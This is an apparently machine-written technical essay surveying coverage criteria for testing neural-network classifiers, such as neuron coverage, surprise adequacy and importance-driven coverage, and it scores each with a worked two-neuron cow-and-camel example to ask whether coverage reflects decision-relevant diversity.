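# Test coverage criteria for neural networks and decision-relevant diversity

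## What a coverage score is meant to tell a tester

A coverage criterion lists things a set of tests should exercise and scores the set by the share it exercises. Software engineers have applied such criteria to ordinary programs since the 1960s. Researchers began designing them for neural networks in 2017, and dozens now exist. Some list a network's internal units, while others list combinations of input features.

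A high coverage score is meant to indicate that the tests have exercised the network thoroughly. But tests can differ in ways that are irrelevant to the network's task. For example, a thousand photographs of the same cow may each have a different background, but the background shouldn't affect whether the network answers "cow" or "camel". Decision-relevant diversity is variation among test inputs in features that bear on the decision. It is an open question whether a higher coverage score indicates this kind of diversity or just variety.

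### Coverage of ordinary programs

A test case is an input on which a tester runs a program, and a test set is a collection of test cases. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997) begins its survey with two simple criteria. Statement coverage requires the test set to run every statement in the program at least once. Branch coverage requires it to take every branch, so that each "if" comes out both true and false. Each score is the percentage of statements or branches covered.

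Nobody can run a program on all its possible inputs, so testers use a coverage score to measure what their limited selection reached. *Productive Coverage* (Ivanković, Petrović and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to a 1963 publication by Miller and Maloney. By 2019, Google was computing coverage daily for a billion lines of code (Ivankovic, Just and Fraser, 2019, *Code coverage at Google*). Safety standards also require coverage. The car industry's ISO 26262 requires statement coverage for components at its lowest integrity level and a stricter criterion, modified condition/decision coverage, at the highest (Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues, 2020, *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*). The stricter criterion requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Ordinary software testing therefore already has a rule that gives credit for a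 change only when it affects a decision.

A low score is more informative than a high one. Arguelles, Ivanković and Bender (2020), three Google engineers, point out that low coverage guarantees that large areas of a product go untested, while high coverage shows only that some test executed the lines. For example, a single test with a divisor of 2 covers a line that divides one number by another, but it misses the crash that a divisor of 0 would cause. The engineers call 60% acceptable, 75% commendable and 90% exemplary, but say that no ideal figure fits every product.

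A coverage score also does not depend on whether the program's outputs are correct. Weyuker (1986), in *Axiomatizing Software Test Data Adequacy*, gave a short proof of why it should not. Suppose a criterion calls a test set adequate only if the program passes every test in it, and suppose also that adding tests can never make an adequate set inadequate. If the program fails on some input, adding that input to an adequate set produces a set that must be adequate by the second assumption but cannot be by the first. Only a program that is correct on every input could therefore have an adequate test set. Weyuker kept the second assumption and dropped the first.

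Established measures of code coverage treat every line as equally important, but developers don't, and this problem matters a good deal for neural networks too. In an experiment at Google, Ivanković and colleagues hid coverage information from the people writing and reviewing about 29,000 randomly chosen code changes. Reviewers who could see it worked a little faster, but there was no evidence that showing it led to better-covered code. Coverage was already very high at the start of most reviews, which left little room for improvement. The team suspected that another reason was that the display marks untested lines without indicating which of them deserve a test. To address this, they pointed developers to untested code that resembles code already well tested or code that often runs in production.

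### Coverage of neural networks

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. For example, it might label a photograph "cow" or "camel". A neural network classifier computes its answer through a series of layers, each made up of many small computing units called neurons. In the simplest design, a neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the total. The number it outputs for a given input is its activation. The first layer receives the raw data, such as pixel values, and the last produces a score for each class, called a logit. The network's answer is the class with the highest logit.

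A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights. It adjusts them over many labelled examples until the network's errors on those examples are small. Gerasimou and colleagues note that LeNet, a small image classifier, has more than 60,000 adjustable parameters, and VGG-16, a larger one, has more than 100 million.

Statement coverage is of little use for testing neural networks. A typical classifier carries out the same multiplications and additions whatever the photograph shows, so one photograph executes practically all of its code. The classifier distinguishes a cow from a camel through its weights and activations. A coverage criterion therefore has to count something in those or in the inputs themselves.

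Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, give a general formula for criteria that look inside the network:

coverage(f, D) = Σ φ(f(unit, D)) / |U|

Here f is the network, D the test set and U the collection of units into which the criterion divides the network. The criterion records how each unit behaves on the test set, and the rule φ turns each record into a number. The score is the average of these numbers over all units. In the simplest case, each unit is one neuron, and φ is 1 if at least one test pushes the neuron's activation past a chosen threshold and 0 otherwise. If the test set does this for four neurons out of ten, it scores 0.4. A unit can also be a combination of neurons, within one layer or across several. Criteria of this form differ only in their choice of units and φ, and the formula doesn't require either choice to relate to the network's decision.

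Testers use coverage scores in two main ways. The first is to judge a test set. *ADEPT* (Kao, Burnham and colleagues, 2026) notes that good performance on a test set does not guarantee good performance on new inputs, so the test set itself needs assessing. The second is to choose between test sets, or to pick a few inputs from a large pool when testers can't afford to have people label them all.

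The other use is to guide the generation of new tests. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, describes the usual loop. A tool starts from a stock of existing inputs, alters them and runs the network on the results. It then uses the coverage score to help choose which inputs to alter next, and how. The loop ends when coverage reaches a target or the computing budget runs out. Guo and colleagues state explicitly that this approach rests on the assumption that exploring more of the network's behaviour makes errors more likely to turn up.

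A misdirected criterion probably does more damage when it guides test generation than when it scores an existing test set. If it rewards new backgrounds, a set of cow photographs with varied backgrounds gets an inflated score, but a generator working to the same criterion will use its whole budget to make more backgrounds.

Many of the errors studied in this literature come from adversarial examples, which are inputs that somebody has altered, usually so slightly that a person sees no difference, to make the network change its answer. The common methods use the network's parameters to calculate how the output responds to a small change in each pixel, then change the pixels in the most damaging direction. Random noise, by contrast, is not chosen to change the answer. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) report that most studies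 of coverage criteria have judged them by how they respond to adversarial examples. They object that inputs can also fool a network without being designed to.

### What makes a score a coverage score

According to Kim and colleagues, a number computed from a test set needs three properties to count as a coverage criterion. All three are familiar from ordinary software.

Adding tests must never lower the score, because whatever one test has exercised stays exercised when others are added. This property, called monotonicity, means that if f is the score and X and Y are test sets with X ⊆ Y, then f(X) ≤ f(Y). Weyuker, who made monotonicity an axiom in 1986, explained that if a program has been tested enough, running a few unnecessary tests should not leave it with too little testing.

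This rule is easy to break by accident. A criterion might score a neuron by the variance of its activations, which is the average squared distance from their mean. In an example from Kim and colleagues, two tests with activations of +10 and −10 give a variance of 100. Adding two tests with activations of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, even though the larger set still includes the first two tests.

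Ignoring any test that would lower the score fixes this problem but breaks the second property, that the order of the tests must not matter. If the tests at +10 and −10 come first, the score reaches 100 and the other two are ignored. If the tests at +5 and −5 come first, the score is 25 after those two and 62.5 after all four. The example is a criticism of neural coverage (NLC), a criterion from 2023 that ignores tests in this way. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times and recomputed the NLC score, the lowest result was up to 10.42% below the highest.

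The third property is a known maximum. Without one, a tester can't turn the score into a percentage or tell when to stop, though the score may still help steer a generator. Zhu and colleagues present a set of axioms under which the empty test set scores 0 and a set containing every possible input scores 1. Some criteria have a maximum that no test set can reach. Weyuker describes a tester who has covered 80% of a program's branches and cannot know whether the remaining 20% need more tests or are branches that no input can trigger. The same can happen in a network if a criterion includes combinations of activations that no input produces.

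Zhu and colleagues' axioms also include a law of diminishing returns, under which the more tests a set already contains, the less a given addition can raise its score. The order of the tests does not affect the final score, but the amount each test adds depends on which tests are already in the set. Comparing two tests fairly means adding each to the same starting set.

These properties do not guarantee that a criterion measures anything relevant. For example, a rule could list sixteen background colours and score a set of animal photographs by the share of those colours that appear in it. Adding photographs would never lower the score, their order would not matter, and the maximum would be 100%. The rule would meet all the formal requirements for a coverage criterion, but a tester could not use it to find out whether the animal varies between photographs.

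### Relevant, irrelevant and spurious features

We need a definition of relevance to explain what such a rule lacks, and Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026) give formal definitions in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*. They define a feature as a property of the input that a person can interpret and a tester can change in a controlled way. Below, x and x′ are two inputs that differ only in the feature φ (not the φ in the coverage formula), and label(x) is the correct answer for x.

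- The feature is task-relevant if at least one such pair exists with label(x) ≠ label(x′).
- It is task-irrelevant if label(x) = label(x′) for every such pair.
- It is spurious if it is task-irrelevant and yet, for at least one such pair, |Fₜ(x′) − Fₜ(x)| > τ. Here Fₜ is the network's logit for the class t in question, and τ is a threshold fixed in advance.

The running example is a classifier that decides whether a person in a photograph is wearing glasses. The glasses are task-relevant because removing them changes the correct answer. Eyebrows, facial expression and sunlight are task-irrelevant, but they are spurious features for this classifier because changing them lowered its confidence and sometimes led it to a wrong answer.

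A feature needs only one pair with different labels to be task-relevant, so many changes to it leave the correct answer the same. For example, glasses with a thicker frame are still glasses. A feature can also be spurious without ever flipping the network's answer, because a large enough shift in the logit is sufficient.

The first two definitions depend only on the correct answers, not on the network. A feature is model-relevant if the network's output depends on it, rightly or wrongly. Chen and colleagues use "influential" in much the same sense, and they stress that not all influential features are task-relevant. A spurious feature is a model-relevant feature that should not be one. Conversely, a network may fail to use a feature it needs, such as the camel's hump.

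These definitions are hard to apply strictly to real photographs, because a tester can rarely change one feature and nothing else. Taking glasses off a face, for example, also alters the shading around the eyes. Chen and colleagues count this as a change to the glasses and ignore the side effects, which seems reasonable but leaves room for judgement.

### A network with two neurons

The difficulty disappears in a network small enough to work out by hand. It has two inputs, each between 0 and 1. Input s describes the animal's shape, from camel-like at 0 to cow-like at 1, and input b describes the background, from desert at 0 to pasture at 1. Two hidden neurons (neurons between the input and the output) each copy one input, so n1 = s and n2 = b. The output score is y = 2·n1, and the network outputs "cow" when y exceeds 1 and "camel" otherwise. Neuron n2 has an activation, but its weight in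 the output is zero.

Suppose the correct answer is "cow" exactly when s exceeds 0.5, so the network is always right. Now take a starting input and two variants of it.

| Input | s | b | n1 | n2 | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting input | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | camel |
| Shape variant | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.8 | cow |
| Background variant | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | camel |

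Shape is task-relevant because switching from the starting input to the shape variant changes the correct answer. It is also model-relevant because y rises from 0.4 to 1.8. Background is neither, because no change in b alters the correct answer or y, so it isn't spurious either.

If the network's output were instead y = 2·n1 + n2, the starting input would score 0.6 and still be classified as "camel", but the background variant would score 1.3, so the network would misclassify a camel in a pasture as a cow. Background would then be spurious, because it would be model-relevant but still task-irrelevant.

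Each variant changes one number in the starting input by 0.7. In the original network, each raises the activation of one hidden neuron from 0.2 to 0.9 and leaves the other unchanged, but only the shape variant changes the answer. A tester who has already run the starting input and has time for one more test could add either variant and see how far the score rises. Comparing the two increases shows whether a coverage criterion gives the variants different credit.

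## The view that a test set should exercise as many internal states as possible

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first coverage criterion for neural networks, which gives a test credit for putting the network into an internal state that no earlier test reached. Most later criteria keep this idea. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) still describes structural criteria, which are defined on neurons and their activations, as the predominant type.

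A neural network's rules are in its weights, not in statements and branches that a tester could check off. Pei and colleagues argue that a neuron is the closest equivalent to a statement, because each transforms the output of earlier ones and passes on the result. A neuron that outputs zero has no influence on the neurons after it, so if no test ever raises its output, the tests can't reveal what goes wrong when it is active.

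They illustrate this with a program that misbehaves on a single input value, which random testing would almost never hit. The counterpart is a network that sorts pictures into cars and faces, with one neuron that detects noses and another that detects red. A clown's face activates both, and the network might call it a car. Ordinary test sets contain few clowns, so the error goes unseen. (Pei and colleagues add that real neurons can't always be matched to one property like this.)

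### Neuron coverage

Write a(n, x) for the activation of neuron n on input x, N for the set of neurons and T for the test set. Neuron coverage with threshold t is

NC(T) = |{n ∈ N : a(n, x) > t for some x ∈ T}| / |N|

This definition counts a behaviour as new when a neuron passes the threshold for the first time. The clown adds nothing to the score because a red car and an ordinary face have already activated the "red" and "nose" neurons. The example supports counting combinations of neurons rather than individual ones, and several later criteria do this.

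As one piece of evidence for neuron coverage, Pei and colleagues ran ten random test inputs through each of fifteen networks, which handled digits, photographs, driving scenes, PDF files and Android apps. The inputs always executed 100% of the code but never activated more than about a third of the neurons at a threshold of 0.75. On three large photograph classifiers, they activated between 0.3% and 1.5%. This confirms that code coverage is useless here, but it is much weaker evidence for neuron coverage, because any measure that is hard to maximize would also fall short of its maximum on ten inputs.

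A second experiment bears more directly on decisions. It used LeNet-5, a digit classifier with 268 neurons, to compare 100 pairs of images of the same digit with 100 pairs of images of different digits. Each image activated about 84 neurons. Two images of the same digit shared 74.2 of them on average, and two images of different digits shared 45.9. Changing the digit, which changes the correct answer, therefore activates new neurons. But even when two images showed the same digit, each activated about ten neurons that the other did not, and neuron coverage counts those the same as neurons activated by a change of digit.

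The third piece of evidence comes from the test generator that gave the paper its name. DeepXplore needs several networks trained for the same task. It takes an image x that all of them assign to class c, picks one network j, and changes the image step by step to increase

Σ_{i≠j} F_i(x)[c] − λ₁·F_j(x)[c] + λ₂·a(n, x)

where F_i(x)[c] is network i's confidence in class c and n is a neuron that no test has yet activated. The first two terms push network j to disagree with the rest, which reveals a probable error without anybody labelling the image. The last term raises coverage. Setting λ₂ to 0 switches it off, so its effect can be isolated.

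Pei and colleagues compared image generation with and without the coverage term three times, using 2,000 digit images. The term raised neuron coverage by only 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points, but it raised what they called the diversity of the generated images by about 19%, 30% and 7%. The number of disagreements found fell each time, for example from 871 to 776. They did not count this as a loss, since a generator can produce any number of disagreements from one root cause by making tiny changes to an image that already causes one.

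However, the experiment measured diversity as the total pixel difference between each generated image and its original, and it allowed DeepXplore only to make the whole image lighter or darker. The extra diversity was therefore extra change in brightness, which is task-irrelevant for reading digits. The change may well have been model-relevant, since the networks disagreed about the altered images, but the experiment doesn't show that the coverage term led to a wider range of errors.

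They also retrained three digit classifiers with 100 generated images added to the training data, and accuracy improved by 1 to 3% more than with the same number of random or adversarial images. They generated those images using the full objective, so the extra improvement can't be attributed to coverage alone.

### Dividing each neuron's range more finely

Neuron coverage is easy to saturate. Sekhon and Fleming (2019), in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, reached 100% coverage on LeNet-1, a digit classifier with 52 neurons, using two inputs, and still found many errors afterward. The score also depends heavily on the activation threshold. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, found that the standard 10,000-image test set covered 100% of neurons in their LeNet-1 with a threshold of 0 and 23.81% with a threshold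 of 0.75.

People who hold this view naturally conclude that a neuron has more than two states. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, objected that a single threshold makes little sense when one neuron's output stays near a high value and another's varies widely around a low one. They also objected to Pei and colleagues' practice of rescaling activations separately for each input, because the same rescaled value then means different things for different inputs. They instead run the training data through the network and record each neuron's lowest and highest activations, low(n) and high(n). They call the interval between these values the neuron's major function region and everything outside it the corner-case region. Four criteria follow.

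k-multisection neuron coverage divides each neuron's interval into k equal sections and counts the sections that the tests reach:

KMNC(T) = Σ_{n ∈ N} (number of n's sections containing a(n, x) for some x ∈ T) / (k·|N|)

Neuron boundary coverage counts activations beyond either end of the interval. Let Upper be the set of neurons that some test pushes above high(n), and Lower the set that some test pushes below low(n). Then

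NBC(T) = (|Upper| + |Lower|) / (2·|N|)

Strong neuron activation coverage keeps only the upper end, because some research on interpreting networks suggested that unusually active neurons carry useful information:

SNAC(T) = |Upper| / |N|

Top-k neuron coverage compares neurons within a layer. If top_k(x, i) is the set of the k most active neurons in layer i on input x, the score is the share of neurons that have been in such a set at least once:

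TKNC(T) = |⋃_{x ∈ T} ⋃_i top_k(x, i)| / |N|

So a new behaviour occurs when a neuron enters a new slice of its usual range, leaves that range, or becomes one of the most active in its layer. A related measure, top-k neuron patterns, counts the distinct combinations of top neurons across all layers. On two large photograph classifiers, 5,000 photographs produced 4,999 different patterns, so almost every photograph counted as a new behaviour, regardless of what it showed.

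Ma and colleagues tested the criteria by taking the 10,000 test images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and adding 10,000 adversarial versions made with one of four attack methods. On LeNet-4, a digit classifier with 148 neurons, adding the images from one attack raised k-multisection coverage with 10,000 sections from 39.7% to 52.3%, boundary coverage from 9.1% to 16.2%, strong activation coverage from 13.5% to 27.7% and top-1 coverage from 62.2% to 66.2%. Neuron coverage barely changed with any of the attacks. They took these results as a sign that the new criteria can detect internal differences between inputs the network handles correctly and inputs it gets wrong.

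But the attack images also doubled the size of the test set, and scores of this kind can't fall when tests are added. There was no comparison with 10,000 more ordinary digits. On LeNet-4, all four attacks brought 10,000-section coverage to between 49.7% and 52.3%, roughly as expected if most of the rise came from the number of images. Strong activation coverage is less open to this objection, since one of the attacks left it unchanged at 13.5%. But it also means that 10,000 attack images pushed no additional neuron past its training maximum. An input can fool a network without causing any unusual activation. Ma and colleagues accept that errors can lie both inside and outside the major function region, and that higher coverage need not mean new defects.

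Sekhon and Fleming counted combinations instead. Their criterion takes every set of three neurons, two in one layer and one in the next, and requires each pair among the three to appear in all four on-off combinations. Across three models that classify digits, ten random inputs scored 30.5% on neuron coverage and 8.9% on this criterion. After 550 generated inputs, the scores were 98.5% and 31%. This kind of criterion could count the clown as adding some coverage, since "nose" and "red" would be on together for the first time, but it would do the same for any other new pairing.

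### Sign-sign coverage

The criteria so far measure neuron activity but not its effects. In *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018) tried to account for these effects by adapting modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), a criterion that aviation guidance applies to the most critical software. For a program that acts when (a > 3 or b = 0) and c ≠ 4, MC/DC requires, among other things, two tests that differ only in whether a > 3 and that lead to different decisions.

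In the networks that Sun and colleagues study, a neuron first computes a weighted sum and then replaces it with zero if it is negative. They call the neuron's sign positive if the sum was zero or more, and negative otherwise. Take a neuron p in one layer and a neuron q in the next. Two tests x₁ and x₂ cover the pair (p, q) if

- p has a different sign on x₁ and x₂,
- every other neuron in p's layer has the same sign on both, and
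- q has a different sign on x₁ and x₂.

Sign-sign coverage is the share of pairs of neurons in adjacent layers that the test set covers. Two tests cover a pair if the neuron in the earlier layer switches on or off between them, no other neuron in that layer switches, and the neuron in the next layer switches too. Three related criteria replace one or both switches with a large enough change in value. Sign-sign coverage is stricter than neuron coverage because a neuron that switches between two tests must be active in one of them, so a test set that covers every pair also activates every neuron.

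The adaptation loosens MC/DC by requiring the other neurons to keep their signs but not their values. In Sun and colleagues' example network, a neuron in the third layer computes 2p − 7r + s from three neurons in the second. On the first input, p = 0.4 and r and s are 0, so the result is 0.8. On the second, p = 0, r = 2 and s = 0, so the result is −14. Of the three second-layer neurons, only p has changed sign, because r's sums of 0 and 2 both count as positive. The pair of p and the third-layer neuron is therefore covered. But switching p off by itself would have lowered the result only to 0, which also counts as positive, so the change of sign in the third layer is due to r.

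Sun and colleagues generated tests for ten small digit classifiers and covered between 86.7% and 100% of pairs. Between 5.8% and 18.9% of the test pairs were adversarial, meaning two very similar images got different answers. Their generator looked for the smallest image change that would cover each pair, so some of the adversarial pairs may be due to that search rather than the criterion. Test sets that weren't built for coverage score far lower. Usman and colleagues measured 5.77% on LeNet-1 and 44.17% on LeNet-4 with the standard digit test set.

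### Surprise coverage

Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, also wanted diverse tests but thought that counting neurons loses too much information, because it treats an activation just above a neuron's training maximum the same as one far above it. They also argued that diversity is more meaningful when measured against the training data, since a network is more likely to fail on unfamiliar inputs. Their criterion scores internal states, but *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* calls it non-structural, while Guo and colleagues group it with criteria that track activity across several layers.

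The method first records the activation trace of each input, α(x), which is the list of activations of a chosen set of neurons. It then computes how far the trace lies from those of the training inputs, in one of two ways. Likelihood-based surprise estimates how densely the training traces are packed around the new one:

LSA(x) = −log f(x), where f(x) = (1/m) · Σᵢ K(α(x) − α(xᵢ))

The sum runs over m training inputs xᵢ, and K is a bell-shaped function that is largest when two traces are identical. For a classifier, the sum includes only training inputs that the network puts in the same class as x. An input with a rarer trace has higher surprise.

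Distance-based surprise is a ratio:

DSA(x) = dist_a / dist_b

Here dist_a is the distance from x's trace to the nearest training trace in the class the network assigns to x, and dist_b is the distance from that training trace to the nearest training trace in any other class. A high value suggests that x lies near or beyond the edge of that assigned class. The measure only works for classifiers, since a network that outputs a steering angle has no classes.

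Surprise coverage turns either measure into a score for a test set X. The tester sets an upper limit U, divides the range from 0 to U into n equal levels and computes

SC(X) = (number of levels that contain the surprise of some x ∈ X) / n

Surprise coverage counts a behaviour as new when it reaches a new level of surprise, up to a set limit. The limit is necessary because surprise has no natural maximum, and Kim, Feldt and Yoo point out that extremely surprising inputs may be irrelevant, such as a traffic sign shown to an animal classifier. Each input falls into only one level, so two inputs that are equally surprising for completely different reasons count once.

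To check the criterion, they started with an ordinary test set and added more varied inputs in steps. For MNIST and for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, each of five steps added 1,000 adversarial examples from a different attack. For Dave-2, a network that steers a car, each of three steps added 700 images that DeepXplore had altered, first with one black rectangle, then with several, then by changing the lighting. The table gives the percentage scores before the first step and after the last.

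| Criterion | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Dave-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood-based surprise coverage | 29.5 → 62.0 | 46.2 → 63.2 | 30.0 → 76.0 |
| Distance-based surprise coverage | 46.0 → 72.3 | 66.2 → 84.1 | not applicable |
| Neuron coverage | 42.7 → 45.5 | 26.2 → 27.0 | 79.6 → 83.1 |
| k-multisection neuron coverage | 68.4 → 77.4 | 28.8 → 34.4 | 33.5 → 37.9 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 6.5 → 43.5 | 6.6 → 24.8 | 0.5 → 6.6 |
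| Strong neuron activation coverage | 10.9 → 57.3 | 12.6 → 47.7 | 1.0 → 13.2 |

On MNIST, five successive attacks raised likelihood-based surprise coverage from 29.5% to 34.9%, 37.1%, 56.3%, 61.9% and 62.0%, with the third contributing more than the other four combined. Neuron coverage was flat at most steps. On Chauffeur, a second steering network, three steps of 1,000 images raised likelihood-based surprise coverage from 48.9% to 58.4% and neuron coverage from 22.1% to 22.8%.

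Kim, Feldt and Yoo concluded that surprise coverage agrees with the earlier criteria except neuron coverage, and they treated this agreement as a check that it measures input diversity. That seems a little circular, because it assumes that the earlier criteria measure diversity. Every step also made the test set larger. The largest jump for Dave-2, from 42% to 76%, came from the change in lighting, which doesn't alter the correct steering angle. DeepXplore had selected those images because they made similar networks disagree, so the change in lighting was probably model-relevant, but it was still task-irrelevant.

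Their retraining experiment did keep the number of images fixed. They retrained networks on 100 altered images drawn from the lowest quarter of the surprise range, the lower half, the lower three quarters or the whole range, and measured performance on all the altered images. Drawing from the whole range gave the best performance in 13 of 23 cases. This is moderately good evidence for the criterion, although a wider range also includes more surprising images, so the sets differed in average surprise as well as in spread.

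Computing time was a practical obstacle because comparing every test with the training data takes a very large number of distance calculations. In *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021) released an equivalent program that cut the time by up to 97% and reproduced part of the original results on MNIST.

### An experiment with test sets of equal size

Usman and colleagues made a comparison that the earlier papers lacked, using fourteen versions of the structural criteria to score six test sets of 800 digit images each. The sets contained one, two, three, five, seven and all ten digits respectively. Eleven of the fourteen versions scored the ten-digit set highest. Neuron coverage with a threshold of 0 was 100% for every set, while sign-sign coverage and a related criterion were 0% for every set. The network's accuracy was between about 96% and 97.5%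 on all six sets, so accuracy alone would not have distinguished them.

This is probably the best evidence for the view, because test set size can't explain the result and the feature that varied was the one the task is about. Usman and colleagues nonetheless concluded that many structural criteria respond poorly to functional diversity and to defects. The experiment shows that scores usually rise when a relevant feature varies, but nobody varied an irrelevant feature by a similar amount to see whether scores rise just as much.

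### The two-neuron network, scored

The small cow-and-camel network allows that comparison. Hidden neuron n1 copies the animal's shape s and n2 copies the background b, but only n1 affects the output y. The starting input (s, b) is (0.2, 0.2). The shape variant raises s to 0.9, and the background variant raises b to 0.9.

The table gives scores for the starting input alone, then with each variant added. The threshold is 0.5, and each neuron's range of 0 to 1 is divided into ten sections. Surprise coverage needs training data, so the example assumes two training inputs, a camel in the desert at (0.2, 0.2) and a cow in a pasture at (0.9, 0.9). It also assumes ten levels that divide the range from 0 to 2. All rows except the last count only hidden neurons.

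| Criterion | Starting input | With shape variant | With background variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 0/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| k-multisection neuron coverage | 2/20 | 3/20 | 3/20 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 0/4 | 0/4 | 0/4 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 0/2 | 0/2 | 0/2 |
| Distance-based surprise coverage | 0/10 | 1/10 | 1/10 |
| Sign-sign coverage | 0/6 | 2/6 | 1/6 |

Each variant pushes one neuron past 0.5 and moves one neuron into a section it had not reached. Neither leaves the range, so boundary and strong activation coverage stay at zero. Top-1 coverage depends on how the tester treats the tie at the starting input, where both neurons are at 0.2. If both count as the most active, neither variant adds coverage. If a rule picks one of them, only the variant that makes the other neuron larger adds coverage.

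The network classifies the background variant as a camel and the shape variant as a cow, and each lies 0.7 from the training input of that class. The training inputs are 0.99 apart, so both variants have a distance-based surprise of about 0.71 and fall in the same level. Their likelihood-based surprise is also equal if K treats the two neurons alike. A tester who has already run the background variant would gain no coverage by adding the shape variant.

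The reason is that, apart from sign-sign coverage, the formulas contain activations, thresholds and training data, but nothing about how a neuron affects the output. The first four rows would be the same whether the weight from n2 to y were 0, 5 or −5. Distance-based surprise uses the network's answer, but only to choose which training inputs to compare with. Counting y as one of the neurons would favour the shape variant here, but Usman and colleagues define their criteria on hidden neurons, and output neurons are a small minority in a large network anyway.

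Sign-sign coverage is a partial exception. No activation in this network is negative, so the last row treats an input or hidden neuron as positive above 0.5 and the output as positive above 1. There are six pairs, four between inputs and hidden neurons and two between hidden neurons and the output. The shape variant flips s, n1 and y, which covers two pairs. The background variant flips b and n2 but not y, which covers one. The relevant change therefore covers more pairs, but the criterion still counts b flipping n2, although n2 has no effect on y. Because the criterion only checks one layer ahead, a change in a deep network can satisfy it many times without affecting the output.

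People who hold this view can reasonably reply that a tester doesn't usually know which neurons matter, and that the error may be in a neuron that ought not to matter. In the altered network with y = 2·n1 + n2, which misclassifies the background variant, neuron coverage would have led the tester to the error, whereas a criterion that counted only task-relevant changes would have ignored it. But the coverage score rises by the same amount when the weight on n2 is zero and there is no error to find. In a network with thousands of neurons, chasing such increases could use up most of the testing effort. *RACC* (2026), which adapts coverage to safety tests of language models, objects for this reason to treating all neurons equally. Importance-driven coverage was an earlier attempt, in 2020, to pick out the neurons that matter.

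## The view that coverage should count only what drives the decision

Gerasimou and colleagues argue against neuron coverage, pointing out that a highly active neuron can still raise the score of a wrong class. They propose first identifying the neurons that contribute most to the network's answers, then counting only new behaviour in those neurons. Other researchers have applied the same principle to paths through the network, hidden features, causal relations or the boundaries between classes.

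All these criteria are based on what influences the network's decisions, so a spurious feature counts as much as a valid one if the network relies on both equally.

### Dividing the score among neurons

Importance-driven coverage begins with relevance propagation, which divides a network's output score among its neurons, layer by layer. For an input x, the method starts from the logit of a class and works backwards. In a layer where every neuron connects to every neuron in the next, the relevance of neuron j is

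R_j = Σ_k [ a(j, x)·w_jk / (Σ_i a(i, x)·w_ik + ε) ] · R_k

Here k runs over the neurons in the next layer, R_k is the relevance that neuron k has already received, w_jk is the weight from j to k, and i runs over all neurons in j's layer. The small number ε prevents division by zero. Each neuron k passes its relevance back to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed to k's sum. A neuron therefore receives a large share if it was very active and had a strong connection to k. Apart from the effect of ε, the shares in each layer add up to the original score.

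In the cow-and-camel network, the starting input (0.2, 0.2) gives y = 2·n1 = 0.4. All of this is attributed to n1, which copies the animal's shape, and none to n2, which copies the background. In the altered network, where y = 2·n1 + n2, the same input gives y = 0.6, with 0.4 attributed to n1 and 0.2 to n2.

Relevance differs from sensitivity, which measures how much the output would change if a neuron's activation did. If the background input b is 0 in the altered network, n2 outputs zero and receives no relevance, even though raising b would raise y. Gerasimou and colleagues prefer relevance because it explains what produced the answer, whereas sensitivity only shows which way the answer could shift. That preference is debatable for testing, because testers often want to know which change would flip the answer.

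The method repeats this calculation for every training input and adds up each neuron's relevance. It then keeps the m neurons with the highest totals in a chosen layer, usually the last hidden layer. Suppose the small network has four training inputs, two camels in the desert and two cows in pastures. On each input s and b are equal, with values of 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 and 1.0 in turn. In the original network, n1 has a total relevance of 4.4 and n2 has 0, so n1 is the important neuron at m = 1.

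### Counting combinations of clusters

The next step divides each important neuron's activations on the training data into clusters. k-means, a standard clustering method, finds k centres such that the values lie as close as possible to their nearest centre. To choose k, Gerasimou and colleagues use the silhouette index, which is the average over all training inputs t of

(B(t) − A(t)) / max(A(t), B(t))

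A(t) is the average distance from t's activation to the others in its cluster, and B(t) is the average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. An index near 1 means the clusters are compact and far apart. The method tries several numbers of clusters for each neuron and keeps the number with the highest index.

For n1, the four training activations fall into a low pair, 0.1 and 0.3, and a high pair, 0.8 and 1.0. The activation of 0.1 is 0.2 from the other low value and on average 0.8 from the high pair, so it scores (0.8 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.75. The average score for all four is about 0.71. Three clusters would average at most 0.33, using the usual convention that a value alone in its cluster scores 0. The method therefore keeps two clusters, with centres at 0.2 and 0.9.

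k-multisection neuron coverage uses equal sections, whereas clusters follow the data. Gerasimou and colleagues argue that inputs with similar features produce activations in the same region, so that different clusters correspond to different features. They did not check this correspondence directly, and a cluster of activation values need not match anything a person would recognise.

The criterion then lists every combination of one cluster from each important neuron. A test covers the combination whose centres lie nearest to its activations, so each test covers exactly one. For a test set Y,

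coverage(Y) = (number of combinations that some y ∈ Y covers) / (number of combinations)

This rule gives credit for the clown's face, provided that the "red" and "nose" neurons are both among the important ones.

However, the number of combinations multiplies with every neuron added. In the experiments of Gerasimou and colleagues, each important neuron had between two and four clusters. Six important neurons gave between 64 and 486 combinations, and twelve gave between 4,096 and 69,984. Using all 84 neurons in the last hidden layer of LeNet-5, with two clusters each, would give 2⁸⁴, or about 1.9 × 10²⁵. A computer running a billion tests per second would need some 600 million years to cover them, even if every test reached a new combination.

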